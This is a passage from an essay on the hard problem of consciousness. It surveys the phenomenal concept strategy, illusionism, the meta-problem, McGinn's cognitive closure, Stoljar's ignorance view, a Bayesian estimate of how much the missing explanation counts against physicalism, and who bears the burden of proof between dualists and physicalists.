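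Ohmura and Kuniyoshi apply the questions to their own theory, the Dual-Laws Model. It describes a system with two levels, in which the lower level changes from moment to moment and the higher level alters the rules governing those changes. They link consciousness to the higher level's influence on the lower. This lets them say a good deal about how consciousness could affect behaviour and why its contents are organised as they are. But they concede that the model does not directly explain "the nature of subjective experience itself".

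They treat the question about experience as a constraint on theories, because a theory that dealt only with that question would be hard to test. This is a sensible way to organise research, but we can't judge a theory only by counting its answers. Even without an account of inheritance, Darwin's theory addressed the question he set out to answer. The Dual-Laws Model could answer the other six questions perfectly and still not outline why there is experience.

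### Leaving things out on purpose

Some researchers deliberately make their theories incomplete. In *Minimal models of consciousness*, Wiese explains that researchers often want a theory to be both complete and general, but that these aims conflict. We might learn a lot about people but little about octopuses from a model that included every relevant detail of the human brain. A minimal model leaves out such details to cover more cases or show more clearly what matters.

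Wiese distinguishes three ways in which a model or measure can be minimal:

- It can be coarse-grained. A description of what the workspace computes, for instance, need not mention neurons.
- It can simplify to the point of distortion. Researchers can't calculate the integrated information in a whole brain, but they can send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how complex the response is. This gives them a rough substitute that helps to distinguish waking from anaesthesia.
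- It can be selective, and include only some of the relevant factors. If a model gives a necessary condition for consciousness, it can rule out systems that don't meet the condition, even if it can't show that any system is conscious.

One of Wiese's main examples is the conscious Turing machine, Lenore and Manuel Blum's mathematical model of a global workspace. The workspace in the human brain could be one implementation of such a machine. Wiese thinks we can gain understanding from this idea before we know whether it is true, as we can from other how-possibly explanations. But he thinks that, for now, researchers need more detailed models to justify the explanations that minimal models offer.

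A global workspace theorist therefore does not have to describe every neuron to offer an acceptable outline, but can safely leave out only what makes no difference to the thing being explained. Physicists can often ignore air resistance when they calculate how a stone falls, because they know what it does and when it is small. The Blums' model leaves out what the machine is made of. That does not matter for explaining how information spreads, but whether it matters for experience depends on why the human workspace has experiences, if it has them, and the model does not explain that.

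## Could explaining why consciousness seems inexplicable be enough?

Some physicalists accept that any theory of the brain will seem to leave experience out, and they try to explain why it seems so. They hope to treat the explanatory gap in a similar way to the moon illusion. The moon looks bigger near the horizon than overhead, but it doesn't grow, so psychologists only have to explain why it seems to.

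Some of them accept that experience exists and say that the gap comes from the concepts we use to think about it. Others, the illusionists, say that experience as philosophers usually describe it does not exist, so there is nothing of that kind to explain.

### Blaming our concepts

Someone who knew the date of every event in history could still wonder what time it is now. This is because the word "now" works differently from a date, not because the history left out a moment. Some philosophers think the explanatory gap similarly comes from the way phenomenal concepts work, which are the concepts we have from having experiences. Daniel Stoljar named this approach the phenomenal concept strategy.

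Supporters of the phenomenal concept strategy disagree about what makes phenomenal concepts special. Chalmers (2006) surveys several proposals in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*. One is that a phenomenal concept is like "now" and just means "this state". Brian Loar, who gave the strategy its classic statement in 1990, thought it was more like the concept someone has of a kind of cactus simply because they can recognise it on sight.

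Balog (2012), in *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, thinks that an experience is part of the concept we use to think about it. When the cook thinks about water, it doesn't matter which neurons are involved, as long as they are connected to water in the right way. But when the cook attends to the burn and thinks "this feeling", the thought is about pain because the pain itself is part of it. The cook doesn't have to describe the pain by what it does.

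Suppose Balog is right and the pain is the firing of C-fibres. The cook can think about the firing by feeling it or by using the concepts of neuroscience. The cook cannot reason from one way of thinking to the other, because thinking about the firing by feeling it involves no description that the neuroscientific concepts could match. So the cook can conceive of the firing without the pain, and no amount of neuroscience will seem to explain why the pain feels like this.

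If a gap would appear even in a purely physical world, finding one is no reason to think the world isn't purely physical. A doctor who knows that flu and malaria both cause fever can't diagnose malaria from the fever alone. Balog offers what she calls the next best thing to a physical explanation of experience, which is an explanation of why we can't have one.

### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers argues that no version of the strategy can succeed. Let C be the proposed fact about our concepts, such as the fact that our thoughts about present experiences contain those experiences. C has to explain our situation, which is that we know what our experiences are like but can't deduce this from the physical facts. The physical facts also have to explain C, or the gap will only have moved from our experiences to our concepts. Chalmers tries to show that C can't meet both conditions:

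1. Either we can conceive of all the physical facts holding without C, or we can't.
2. If we can, the physical facts do not explain C, just as they do not explain experience if we can conceive of zombies.
3. If we can't, then the zombies we conceive of must have C too, since they are physically just like us.
4. But zombies are not in our situation. We know what our experiences are like, and they have no experiences to know about.
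5. So if zombies have C, C does not explain our situation.
6. Either way, C fails one of the two conditions.

The argument assumes only that we can conceive of zombies, which most supporters of the strategy accept. It does not assume that zombies could exist.

Chalmers defends the fourth step by imagining a zombie version of Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room. When Zombie Mary comes out and looks at a tomato, she gains the ability to sort red things from green ones, and perhaps she can think "I am in this state now". But she does not find out what it is like to see red, because seeing red isn't like anything for her. Chalmers also imagines two zombies arguing about whether they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond how they function. Chalmers and Balog would both side with the one who says yes if the two were people, but the zombie who says no seems to be right.

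He then asks what an engineer should expect from a system built to a design like Balog's, in which a thought about an inner state contains that state. If the engineer swapped in a different state that did the same job, the system would work exactly as before. So it seems to know only that it is in *this* state, not what the state is like. Chalmers calls this kind of account thin, because physics might explain it but it doesn't explain what Mary learns. The engineer could instead specify from the start that the inner state is an experience. Chalmers calls that account thick. It might explain what Mary learns, but only by assuming what physicalists were supposed to explain.

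### One fact under two descriptions

Carruthers and Veillet, among others, defend the strategy against this argument in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*. One possible defence is to deny the fourth step. Perhaps zombies have states that play the part in their lives that experiences play in ours. A zombie that says "I am conscious" would then mean that it has those states, and it would be right. Chalmers replies that when people conceive of a zombie, they are thinking of a creature with no inner life, not one whose inner life is as rich as ours but different.

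Balog accepts the fourth step but denies that the conclusion threatens physicalism. In her view, C is a single fact that meets both conditions, but each under a different description. If we describe C as a thought containing *this feeling*, C explains how we know what the feeling is like, but the physical facts don't explain C. If we describe C as one pattern of neural activity containing another, the physical facts explain C, but C doesn't explain what we know.

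Chalmers can object that there is now a gap between the two descriptions of C. Balog agrees, and says it is the original gap again, with the same cause. Anyone who insists that such a gap must separate two different facts is relying on the principle the strategy challenges. Chalmers thinks this defence is circular. Balog replies that his argument is circular in the same way, and calls the result a stalemate.

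Balog's reply protects physicalism from the dilemma, but it makes the strategy less useful than it first appeared. If C is described in neural terms, we can predict from C that a creature would have two ways of thinking about some of its states and no way to reason from one to the other. We can't predict that the creature would learn what anything is like from either way of thinking unless we assume that the neural state is an experience. Balog's account can explain to someone who already believes this why it is hard to see, but it doesn't help someone who is undecided understand how the state could be an experience.

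In *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, Papineau (2019) doubts that people are puzzled by consciousness because the facts about experience can't be deduced. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether those facts are unusual in being impossible to deduce, so he thinks it unlikely that ordinary people are puzzled because they have noticed this. He attributes their puzzlement to intuitive dualism, which a materialist can reject without denying that experience is real.

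### Treating experience as an illusion

Illusionists think that experience itself does not exist. *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (Frankish, 2016) compares the options to the ways a scientist might react to someone who seems to move objects by thought alone. The scientist could add psychic forces to physics, accept that the power is real and explain it by a known force such as electromagnetism, or look for the trick. Dualists react to consciousness in the first way, most physicalists in the second, and illusionists in the third.

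Illusionists accept that the cook's brain has registered a burn and that the cook is in a state that commands attention, but they deny that the state also has a feel. They think introspection gives us a simplified and distorted picture of complicated brain states, and that what we take for the feel of pain is a feature of that picture. Frankish calls the physical properties that cause this mistake quasi-phenomenal. Quasi-phenomenal redness, for example, is whatever property of a brain state typically makes us represent ourselves as having an experience with a reddish feel.

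Dennett compares consciousness to the icons on a computer screen. Dragging a file into a folder is a good way to control the machine, although nothing inside it looks like a file or a folder. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey prefers the Penrose triangle, a drawing of three straight bars joined at right angles in a way that is impossible in three dimensions. Richard Gregory built a solid object that looks like one, but only from one angle. Someone who took it for a real Penrose triangle could never work out how it fits into ordinary space, but walking around it would soon show them how the illusion works.

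Balog (2023) points out in *The Abolition of Phenomena* that illusionists can argue for their view from premises dualists use in the zombie argument. The shared premises are that we can conceive of zombies, that whatever we can conceive of in this way is possible, and that if experience exists and zombies are possible, physicalism is false. Dualists add that experience exists and conclude that physicalism is false, while illusionists add that physicalism is true and conclude that experience does not exist. Balog accepts neither argument because she rejects the step from what is conceivable to what is possible.

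Frankish also challenges the many physicalists who say that experiences have a feel, but that we are wrong to think of it as private, impossible to describe or independent of what the brain does. He asks what they think is left of the feel without those features. It has to be more than a quasi-phenomenal property, or they are illusionists without admitting it, but it also has to be something that science can explain. He doubts that anything meets both conditions.

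Illusionism changes what is to be explained, as Carruthers did when he proposed to describe experiences from the outside. But illusionists have a better reason for the change, because they think that brain activity has no feel to explain. If they are right, their explanation passes the first test of an outline, but if not, it explains something other than what we set out to explain.

### The meta-problem

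Everyone in this dispute needs to explain why people find consciousness so puzzling. Chalmers named this task in *The meta-problem of consciousness* (2018). The meta-problem is to explain why we think there is a hard problem. Chalmers uses "problem intuitions" to mean our dispositions to judge, for instance, that experience isn't physical, that a robot might lack it, or that Mary learns something when she leaves her room.

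Making judgements and reporting them are functions, so the meta-problem looks like one of Chalmers's easy problems. To keep it easy, he wants researchers to describe the intuitions without mentioning experience. For example, they might try to explain why people believe they have special properties that are hard to explain. According to Balog, in *Disillusioned*, Chalmers thinks the most promising solution is that the brain has a model of its own states that leaves out how they work. The model represents us as being directly in touch with simple qualities, so that is how we describe ourselves.

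Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, look for the solution in our social lives instead. Their explanation goes roughly like this:

1. Human beings badly want others to understand what is going on inside them. Babies point at things just to share them, and they become distressed if a parent's face suddenly goes blank. Other apes show no sign of trying to tell one another what their experiences are like.
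2. This desire led people to invent words, pictures and other public ways of representing their inner lives.
3. These carry much less information than the senses do. The optic nerve delivers about ten million bits a second, while an adult reading at normal speed takes in about 190, which is roughly fifty thousand times less.
4. So whatever people say about an experience leaves most of it out. They notice the remainder, and because they go on hoping that someone could understand them perfectly, no explanation satisfies them.

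A theory can explain earthquakes without making the reader feel one. Fernando and colleagues think the hard problem persists because we expect more from a theory of experience, something like giving the reader the experience it explains.

This does quite well on the four tests as an outline of why people are puzzled. It sticks to explaining the puzzlement, attributes it to a desire and a narrow channel, and gives a reason why the two together would leave people dissatisfied. It also leaves gaps that researchers could fill, such as whether people who care less about being understood are less troubled by the hard problem.

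The proposal is weakest on the third test. A waterfall is also too detailed to put into words, but nobody concludes that it isn't physical. Fernando and colleagues say that the feel of an English breakfast contains more information than any vocabulary could encode. The feel of a pinprick or a plain patch of red contains much less, but it is just as hard to see how a brain could produce it. So the proposal is better at explaining why experience is hard to describe than why it seems not to be physical.

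It is also unclear how many people have the intuitions that need explaining. In *No Problem*, Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) use a cross-cultural study to argue that problem intuitions are not widespread. If they are right, a desire that all human beings share can't be the whole explanation. Fernando and colleagues could answer that the desire takes different forms in different places. They regard talk of a hard problem as one local expression of it, and find others in the many myths about people who once understood one another perfectly.

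Balog thinks no explanation of this kind will work unless it mentions experience. She imagines yogis who can recognise some of their own brain states directly, although there is nothing it is like to be in those states. They learn nothing about the underlying mechanism from their concepts of these states, and they seem to know immediately which state they are in. These are nearly all the features of Chalmers's favoured solution, but Balog thinks the yogis would not be puzzled. She says that to explain why we are puzzled, we have to add that our states feel like something.

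An illusionist can question whether the yogis would be so calm. If their brains also represented these states as having simple, vivid qualities, they might say everything we say about experience. Balog grants that neuroscientists could in principle explain the brain processes that go with our intuitions, and so presumably also the mouth movements of a philosopher saying "consciousness is a mystery". She denies only that this would explain the intuitions as we ordinarily understand them.

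### Would a solution answer the original question?

Fernando and colleagues concede that even if neuroscientists traced those words back through the philosopher's brain and explained every step, this would neither prove nor disprove that there is a gap. White gives a reason to agree in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*. Each of the main positions on the hard problem has its own account of why people say such things, and White thinks we can't tell which account is correct without first taking a side.

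A solution might still affect what we are entitled to believe. If a thermometer is stuck at twenty degrees, its reading is no evidence that the room is at twenty degrees, even on a day when it is. Similarly, if we would believe that we were conscious whether or not we were, we may seem to have no good reason to believe it. This argument is strongest against dualists. If brain processes alone produce the belief, and those processes could have occurred without any experience, it looks like luck that the belief is true. Chalmers admits that it is hard to avoid a sense of coincidence.

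Identity theorists have a better answer. If pain is a brain process, it can be one of the causes of the cook's belief that the hand hurts, even if a neuroscientist lists those causes without using the word "pain". Similarly, a chemist who explains rust by mentioning H2O has not shown that water played no part in it. So a complete solution to the meta-problem would not discredit the belief in experience unless we had some other reason to think that experience is not among the processes in the solution.

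Carruthers expects even more from a solution. Black's *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy* (2020) describes Carruthers's present view that global workspace theory explains consciousness because it explains why we find consciousness so puzzling. The explanation of our puzzlement depends on information reaching the systems we use to reflect on our own minds, and animals' brains resemble the human workspace to different degrees and in different respects. Carruthers infers that for most animals there is no fact about whether they are conscious. Black objects that people's minds also differ, so by the same reasoning there would be no fact about whether young children, or even other adults, are conscious.

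Black also says that scientists who study consciousness rarely set out to explain why people find it puzzling. He is right that this is an odd thing to try to explain, since people who wonder whether a fish on a hook is in pain are not asking whether the fish would find its pain mysterious.

Illusionists will say that those people are asking a confused question. The usual reply is that an illusion of pain would be just as bad as real pain. The moon can look bigger than it is because its appearance is separate from its size, but if the cook's hand seems to hurt, the cook is already in pain. Balog argues that appearance and reality are the same in experience, so anyone aware of what appears to be a pain is in pain. Love (2026) makes a related complaint about Dennett in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*: if our conviction that there is something more to seeing red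 is not evidence that there is, what are first-person reports evidence of?

Illusionists answer that something can seem true without the seeming itself feeling like anything. A bank's records can show money that isn't in the vault, although the records have no experiences. Likewise, for the cook to seem to have a feeling is for the cook's brain to represent one and for the cook to be disposed to judge and act accordingly. Frankish insists that the representation must have no feel of its own, because otherwise illusionists would be explaining one feeling by another. Its content has to come from its role in the brain, including its links with other representations and with behaviour. An illusionist can reply to Love that first-person reports are evidence of how the brain represents its own states.

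Balog calls this hand-waving. People could invent the unicorn because they had already seen horses and horns. The concept of how a burn feels does not seem to be built from parts we could have found elsewhere, so it is hard to see how the brain could represent that feel, and countless others, if nothing has ever had them.

This doesn't refute illusionism, because the objection that every seeming is an experience assumes what illusionists deny. But Balog has identified something they need to explain. Visitors can walk round Gregory's triangle and see how the trick works, but as the philosopher Derk Pereboom has pointed out, we have no second angle from which to check introspection. The case for an illusion therefore depends heavily on a convincing account of how the brain produces it, and in *Not Disillusioned* (2016), Frankish admitted that illusionists could so far offer only "vague sketches"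 of one.

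## Does the lack of an agreed outline count against physicalism?

Illusionists lack details, but so do other physicalists. Physicalists have proposed many accounts of how a brain could have experiences, or seem to have them, but none that most physicalists accept as an outline. A dualist may take this as a sign that there is no physical explanation. Many physicalists answer that people once said life had no physical explanation, and were wrong.

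### Was life the same kind of mystery?

Vitalists held that physics and chemistry could not explain living things, so living things must contain something more, such as a vital force. In *The Hornswoggle Problem*, Patricia Churchland (1996) remembers a high school biology teacher who still believed this. He could not imagine how living things could come from dead molecules, and concluded that biologists and chemists would never explain it. Dennett similarly imagines a vitalist who insists that there is a "hard problem" of life. People who are baffled by consciousness may be making the same mistake when they conclude that it has no physical explanation.

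In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers replies that the puzzles of life and consciousness were never alike. Vitalists wanted to know how a merely physical system could organise itself, adapt and reproduce. These are all functions, and biologists answered the vitalists by finding mechanisms that perform them. Chalmers thinks that even vitalists never asked why life should accompany these functions, and that this is why Dennett had to make his vitalist up.

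The embryologist Hans Driesch, one of the best-known vitalists, fits Chalmers's description. In 1891 he shook apart the first two cells of sea urchin embryos, expecting each cell to grow into half an animal. Instead, a single cell could grow into a complete but smaller larva. Driesch came to believe that no machine could do this, because half a machine cannot rebuild the whole, and that something non-physical must therefore direct the embryo's growth. His reason for vitalism was something the embryo did, so biologists could remove that reason by explaining how each cell carries what it needs to build the whole animal.

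Chalmers gives a different reply to a comparison with light. The philosopher Paul Churchland imagines a nineteenth-century thinker who says that physics leaves out luminescence, since a universe physically just like ours could be completely dark. Chalmers answers that we can make sense of such a universe only by supposing that the same electromagnetic waves travel through it but nobody has the experience of seeing. The example seems convincing because it relies on the puzzle about consciousness.

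Defenders of the comparison with life can say that this is much clearer in hindsight. We now think of growth and reproduction as what needed explaining because those are what biologists explained. Churchland's teacher asked how "life itself" could emerge, and he may not have meant only the functions. Until people understood how organisms work, they had little reason to ask whether there was more to being alive than that. Perhaps people who understood the brain equally well would lose interest in asking for anything beyond its functions.

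They might, but the history of vitalism shows only that people can be mistaken when they feel strongly that science could never explain something. Chalmers thinks this case is different because we know from our own experience that there is something to explain besides what the brain does. Anyone who rejects that reason has to argue against it directly, as deflationists do.

### What can we conclude from not knowing?

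Churchland objects mainly to the form of the dualist's reasoning. People start from the premise that we understand very little about a phenomenon and conclude that nobody could ever explain it, or at least not in terms of some particular kind of property. This is an argument from ignorance, and the conclusion does not follow. Adding "I cannot imagine how anyone could explain it" doesn't help, she says, because that is only a fact about the speaker.

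She also thinks people are bad at judging which problems are hard. Finding out what stars are made of seemed hopeless because nobody could fetch a sample, but it became fairly easy once scientists learned that each element leaves its own pattern in the light it gives off. Before 1953, many biologists believed they would have to work out how proteins fold before they could learn how parents pass on their traits. But the structure of DNA gave them the basic explanation of inheritance decades before anyone could reliably predict how a protein would fold.

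Churchland doubts that we are closer to solving the so-called easy problems than to explaining consciousness. A person's signature looks recognisably the same whether they write it with either hand, with a foot or with a pen between their teeth, even though these use different muscles, most of which have never been used for writing. She said in 1996 that neuroscientists lacked important ideas about how the brain does this, as well as the details. If someone claims to be able to imagine an explanation of such abilities but not of consciousness, Churchland asks what they are imagining. If it is only that some neurons pass signals to others until the hand moves, they could equally say of consciousness that "the interneurons do it."

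Here she seems to miss a difference. A vague story about neurons passing signals to muscles gives some idea of why the hand would move, because signals can make muscles contract, but a similar story about consciousness gives no idea of why anything would hurt. Only the first story begins to meet the third of the four tests.

Churchland is right that we can't prove physicalism false from our ignorance alone. But ignorance can be evidence. McGinn, whom she accuses of arguing from ignorance, calls the charge "garbled" in The New York Review of Books because we can sometimes infer knowledge from the fact that we don't know something. If you look around a small, well-lit room and don't see an elephant, you can safely conclude that there isn't one, but you can conclude very little from not seeing a flea. So we need to ask whether we should have expected to find an outline by now if physicalism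 were true.

### McGinn's hidden property

In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn argues that we should never expect to find such an outline, even though consciousness has a natural explanation. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if it cannot form a concept of that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons still exist.

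A mind may also be able to notice a problem that it can't solve. McGinn imagines a creature whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived, which is how David Hume thought human minds work. It could notice that the pressure of a gas in a sealed container rises with its temperature, and wonder why. But it could never find out, because it could not form the idea of a molecule. McGinn thinks we are in a similar position with consciousness:

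1. The brain has some natural property, P, that makes it the basis of consciousness.
2. We could look for P by examining our own experience or by studying the brain.
3. Examining our experience won't reveal P, because introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain.
4. Studying the brain won't reveal P either.
5. So we cannot find out what P is.

McGinn defends the fourth step in two stages. He first argues that we could never perceive P. We perceive things as laid out in space, and an experience doesn't seem to consist of smaller processes in space the way a liquid consists of molecules. He challenges readers to think of anything they could see in a brain that would remove the mystery.

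McGinn then argues that we couldn't work out what P is from what we do perceive. People arrived at the idea of a molecule by imagining much smaller versions of ordinary objects. If nothing we see in the brain would explain consciousness, neither would smaller things of the same sort. McGinn allows that scientists can make bolder inferences, but he thinks they would introduce only what they need to explain their observations. Since nobody observes an experience by looking at a brain, scientists would never need to introduce the property that explains it.

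He has a further reason for pessimism. To understand how a bat's brain produces the experience of finding its way by echoes, he says, we would have to know what that experience is like. But we can form concepts only of the kinds of experience we have. So even if we could explain our own experiences, we could not explain those of bats or Martians.

McGinn finds all this reassuring. He thinks the brain produces consciousness no more miraculously than the liver produces bile, and that the explanation may even be quite simple, since consciousness seems to have evolved long before language. In *Consciousness Demystified*, he writes that people who think consciousness must be strange in itself are "projecting their ignorance onto reality".

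But McGinn's argument supports physicalism less than it may seem to. He assumes that P exists because he thinks that links between brain and mind can't be brute and that consciousness, like life, must have arisen naturally from matter. A dualist who believes in basic psychophysical laws will reject that assumption. McGinn also says that, because we can't grasp P, we can't know whether the firing of C-fibres necessitates pain. If he is right, nobody could refute physicalism by pointing out that the explanation is missing, or confirm it by finding the explanation.

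### Does McGinn have an argument?

McGinn has an intuition that we could never see how the brain produces consciousness, and Rowlands notes that he offers reasons for trusting it rather than a proof. Rowlands objects that these reasons just restate the intuition. When McGinn challenges us to think of something visible in the brain that would remove the mystery, he relies on us already feeling that nothing could. When he adds that spatial properties are the wrong kind, he has only replaced "physical" with "spatial". Someone who doesn't share the intuition has no reason to agree that imagining smaller things of the same sort couldn't help.

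This seems a fair criticism of the fourth step. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, agrees that McGinn presents an intuition, and attributes that intuition to a "naive empiricism", an overly simple view of how our concepts depend on our senses.

McGinn also considers introspection and brain research separately, but scientists can use them together. A neuroscientist who records from someone's brain while the person describes a pain has two kinds of observation to explain. Explaining how they are related might require a concept that scientists wouldn't have reached from either alone. McGinn's point that we don't need P to explain observations of the brain doesn't rule this out.

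Finding the right theory may also be easier than becoming comfortable with it. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), a reply to McGinn, makes a similar point in its title, and physics offers some support for it. Physicists use quantum mechanics with great success, although many of them say they can't picture what it describes. But this helps only if we could recognise that the theory explained experience.

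### Slugs on a mosaic

Daniel Stoljar also blames our ignorance, but he doesn't need to say that it will last forever. In *Ignorance and Imagination* (2006), he argues that there is a kind of non-experiential fact that matters to experience and that we don't know about. Conscious Entities' *Ignorance is the answer* (2006) describes how he sets up the problem, as a conflict between three claims that all look plausible:

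1. There are truths about experience.
2. If there are, each of them is entailed by some truth that is not about experience.
3. If there are, not all of them are entailed by truths that are not about experience.

Illusionists reject the first claim, dualists reject the second, and Stoljar rejects the third. People believe the third claim largely because they seem able to conceive of zombies. Many physicalists grant that we can, but according to the review of *Ignorance and Imagination* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stoljar thinks physicalism would be in serious trouble if we really could. He thinks we only seem to conceive of them, because we don't know all the relevant physical facts. If we did, we would see why a creature physically identical to the cook would have to feel the burn.

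He illustrates this with slugs that live on a mosaic. The tiles are triangles and wedges, and the wedges fit together to make circles. The slugs can detect triangles and whole circles, but not single wedges. Some of them can't understand how triangles could add up to a circle, so they conclude that circles are a basic feature of the mosaic. They are wrong, because every circle is made of wedges, but they have no way of knowing that.

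Conscious Entities objects that the dualist slugs are right about something important, since the mosaic does contain two basic kinds of thing. Stoljar can reply that they misidentify the second kind as circles, which stand for experiences. Circles are not basic, and facts about wedges are not facts about circles. Still, if the missing facts differed from anything in physics as much as wedges differ from triangles, a dualist might reasonably feel half vindicated.

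*Consciousness and Its Objects*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a later book by McGinn, considers a more serious objection to this approach. If zombies would seem just as conceivable once we knew every physical fact, then our ignorance is irrelevant, and we may as well argue as if we already knew them all. Chalmers's argument about structure and dynamics gives a reason to expect that zombies would still seem conceivable, since it is meant to apply to undiscovered physical facts too.

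Stoljar can question how anyone could know what undiscovered facts are like. Broad's puzzle about silver chloride is a good example of a gap that came from ignorance, since he lacked quantum mechanics. But quantum mechanics gave chemists a better account of structure and dynamics, which was what they needed to explain how silver chloride behaves. If Chalmers is right, an explanation of experience would need facts of some other kind, and Stoljar doesn't say what they might be.

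He has another way to support his view. As *The role of ignorance in the problem of consciousness* explains, most of his arguments target other materialists' accounts of why dualism appeals to people. If those accounts fail, ignorance becomes a more plausible explanation. But even a successful argument of this kind would only tell us why we have no outline. It would not give us one, because it doesn't identify what explains consciousness.

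### How much should a missing outline change our minds?

McGinn and Stoljar both describe ways in which physicalism, or something close to it, could be true even though nobody has an outline. Such a possibility is enough to block a proof that physicalism is false, but it doesn't show that the missing outline is no evidence against physicalism. That would require the failure to find an outline to be about as likely if physicalism is true as if dualism is.

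A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose someone thinks that physicalism is four times as likely as dualism, for reasons that have nothing to do with whether there is an outline. Simplicity might be one such reason. Suppose they also think that if dualism is true, there was a 0.95 chance that nobody would have an agreed outline by now. The chance is less than 1 because people might have agreed on a bad one. Finally, suppose they put the chance of having no agreed outline at 0.6 if physicalism is true. Bayes' rule tells them to multiply their original odds by the ratio of the two chances:

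4 × (0.6 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 2.5

They should now think physicalism is about two and a half times as likely as dualism. If those are the only two options, its probability has fallen from 80% to about 72%. If they put the chance of failure under physicalism at 0.9 instead of 0.6, the odds are about 3.8 to 1 and the probability is 79%, so the missing outline hardly matters. Dualism becomes the more likely view only if they put that chance below about 0.24.

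The main dispute is over that last number. Phenomenal concept strategists should put it close to 1, since they expect every physical theory to seem to leave experience out. So should many deflationists, who think good outlines already exist but people can't bring themselves to accept them. Someone who thinks a physical explanation of experience should be no harder to sketch than one of heredity will choose a much lower number.

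After a search has failed for long enough, people can easily choose the number after the fact and say they never expected success. Physicalists who say this now should have reasons that would have made sense before the search began, such as Block's comparison with philosophers who lacked the concept of kinetic energy. Dualists can make the mistake of counting the same failure twice. Someone who gave physicalism odds of only 4 to 1 partly because of the failure shouldn't lower the odds for it again.

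### Evidence against physicalism or against our methods?

Some physicalists think that present-day neuroscience and physics contain all the ideas we need to explain consciousness. Others, including Stoljar, think that we are missing something. The failure to find an outline counts much more heavily against the first view. We can see this by dividing the 80% equally between the two kinds of physicalism and giving each its own chance that we would fail to find an outline, with the two chances averaging 0.6 as before.

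| | Probability before | Chance of no agreed outline by now | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism is true and our present concepts are good enough | 40% | 0.3 | 18% |
| Physicalism is true but we lack the concepts we need | 40% | 0.9 | 54% |
| Dualism is true | 20% | 0.95 | 28% |

The probability of physicalism as a whole again falls from 80% to 72%. But the view that our present concepts are good enough loses more than half of its probability, and the view that physicalists need new concepts gains more than dualism does. Like the earlier numbers, these are invented. They show that someone can be seriously discouraged about current research without becoming much more sympathetic to dualism.

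Astronomers had a similar experience with Mercury, another of Churchland's examples of a misjudged problem. Mercury's closest point to the sun shifts slightly faster than it should under Newton's laws. Many astronomers thought this was a minor difficulty, and some spent years looking for an unseen planet that might be causing it. Einstein explained the shift in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. The long failure to explain it had been evidence against Newton's theory, but hardly anyone took it as evidence that something non-physical was moving Mercury.

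A dualist can object that Einstein's theory was still recognisably physics. If physicalists may call any future discovery physical, then no failure could count against them. This worry is reasonable, but Stoljar's second claim suggests a limit. The new facts must not be about experience, and they must entail the facts about experience. Panpsychists who explain our experiences by the experiences of particles would not meet these conditions, and neither would someone who had to add a basic psychophysical law.

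Physicalism with that limit could be false, but more years of failure with the same tools would be little evidence against it. In the table, the chance of failure is nearly the same for physicalists who expect to need new concepts as for dualists. Further failure would mostly confirm that the tools are inadequate. Dualists who want to seriously challenge this kind of physicalism need an argument like Chalmers's, which is meant to cover physical concepts that nobody has thought of yet.

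## Who has the burden of proof, dualists or physicalists?

When neither side in a dispute can prove its case, people often argue about who wins by default. A physicalist may say that we should believe only in physical things until someone shows that anything else exists. A dualist may answer that pain seems nothing like a brain process, so we should assume they are different until someone explains how they could be the same. Each is saying that the other has the burden of proof, meaning that the other must give reasons or lose by default.

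### Where burdens of proof come from

The phrase "burden of proof" comes from the law. According to Cargile's *On the Burden of Proof*, a judge would accept some claims as true and decide which side had to prove the others. Philosophers have no judge, so anyone who says that only the other side has to prove its case needs to explain why.

In *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, Dare and Kingsbury (2008) argue that there is seldom a good explanation for why one side alone should bear the burden of proof. They think one-sided burdens belong mainly to law and formal debate, which don't aim simply at the truth. A criminal court acquits a defendant when the evidence is evenly balanced, because punishing an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. But balanced evidence is no reason to believe that the defendant is innocent. In most discussions, according to Dare and Kingsbury,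 everyone owes reasons for their claims.

Aijaz and colleagues, in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, think this is right about one kind of burden and wrong about another. An attitudinal burden requires you to have enough evidence for what you believe or do, while a dialectical burden requires you to present evidence to other people.

Suppose a man is deciding whether to climb a borrowed ladder to clean the gutters. He shouldn't climb it without good evidence that it is safe, but he can stay on the ground without evidence that the ladder is unsafe, because a fall would be much worse than dirty gutters. So the attitudinal burden is uneven. If he only wanted to know whether the ladder was safe, the burden would be even. Any evidence that made "safe" more likely would make "unsafe" less likely by the same amount, and he would have no reason to demand more evidence for one than for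 the other.

The dialectical burden can be uneven even when people care only about the truth, because they have limited time. If a stranger says that his name is Chris, it would be silly to ask him for proof. If he says that the Crimean War never happened, he should explain why he thinks so before anyone spends time checking. Sometimes the burden falls on whoever can most easily produce the evidence, which is one reason tax authorities ask people to report their own income. The burden can also shift. Once the stranger has offered some decent evidence about the war, the people who disagree with him have to answer it.

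If we only want to know whether dualism or physicalism is true, neither side may believe its view on weaker evidence than the other. At most, either side can claim that its opponents should argue first. Deciding whether to climb a ladder is different, because the risk of falling can justify demanding stronger evidence that the ladder is safe than that it isn't.

### Lycan's rule

In *Free Will and the Burden of Proof*, William Lycan, a materialist, proposes as a general rule that anyone who says a thing is necessary, or says it is impossible when it isn't obviously so, owes an argument. He therefore places the burden on those who say we couldn't have free will in a deterministic world. Many people assume the reverse, that anyone who thinks we could has to explain how, for example by defining free action in a way that allows it.

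Physicalists might welcome this rule. When asked how a brain could have feelings, they can reply that nobody has shown that it couldn't. The rule does apply to many dualists. Balog points out in *The Rise and Fall of the Mind-Body Problem* that if the zombie argument works, it shows, without any observation of brains, that no purely physical creature could be conscious. Dualists who make such a strong claim about what is impossible owe an argument for it.

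But physicalists also claim that something is impossible. They say experience has to accompany the physical facts, so there could not be zombies. This isn't obvious either, so by Lycan's rule both sides have to argue for their claims.

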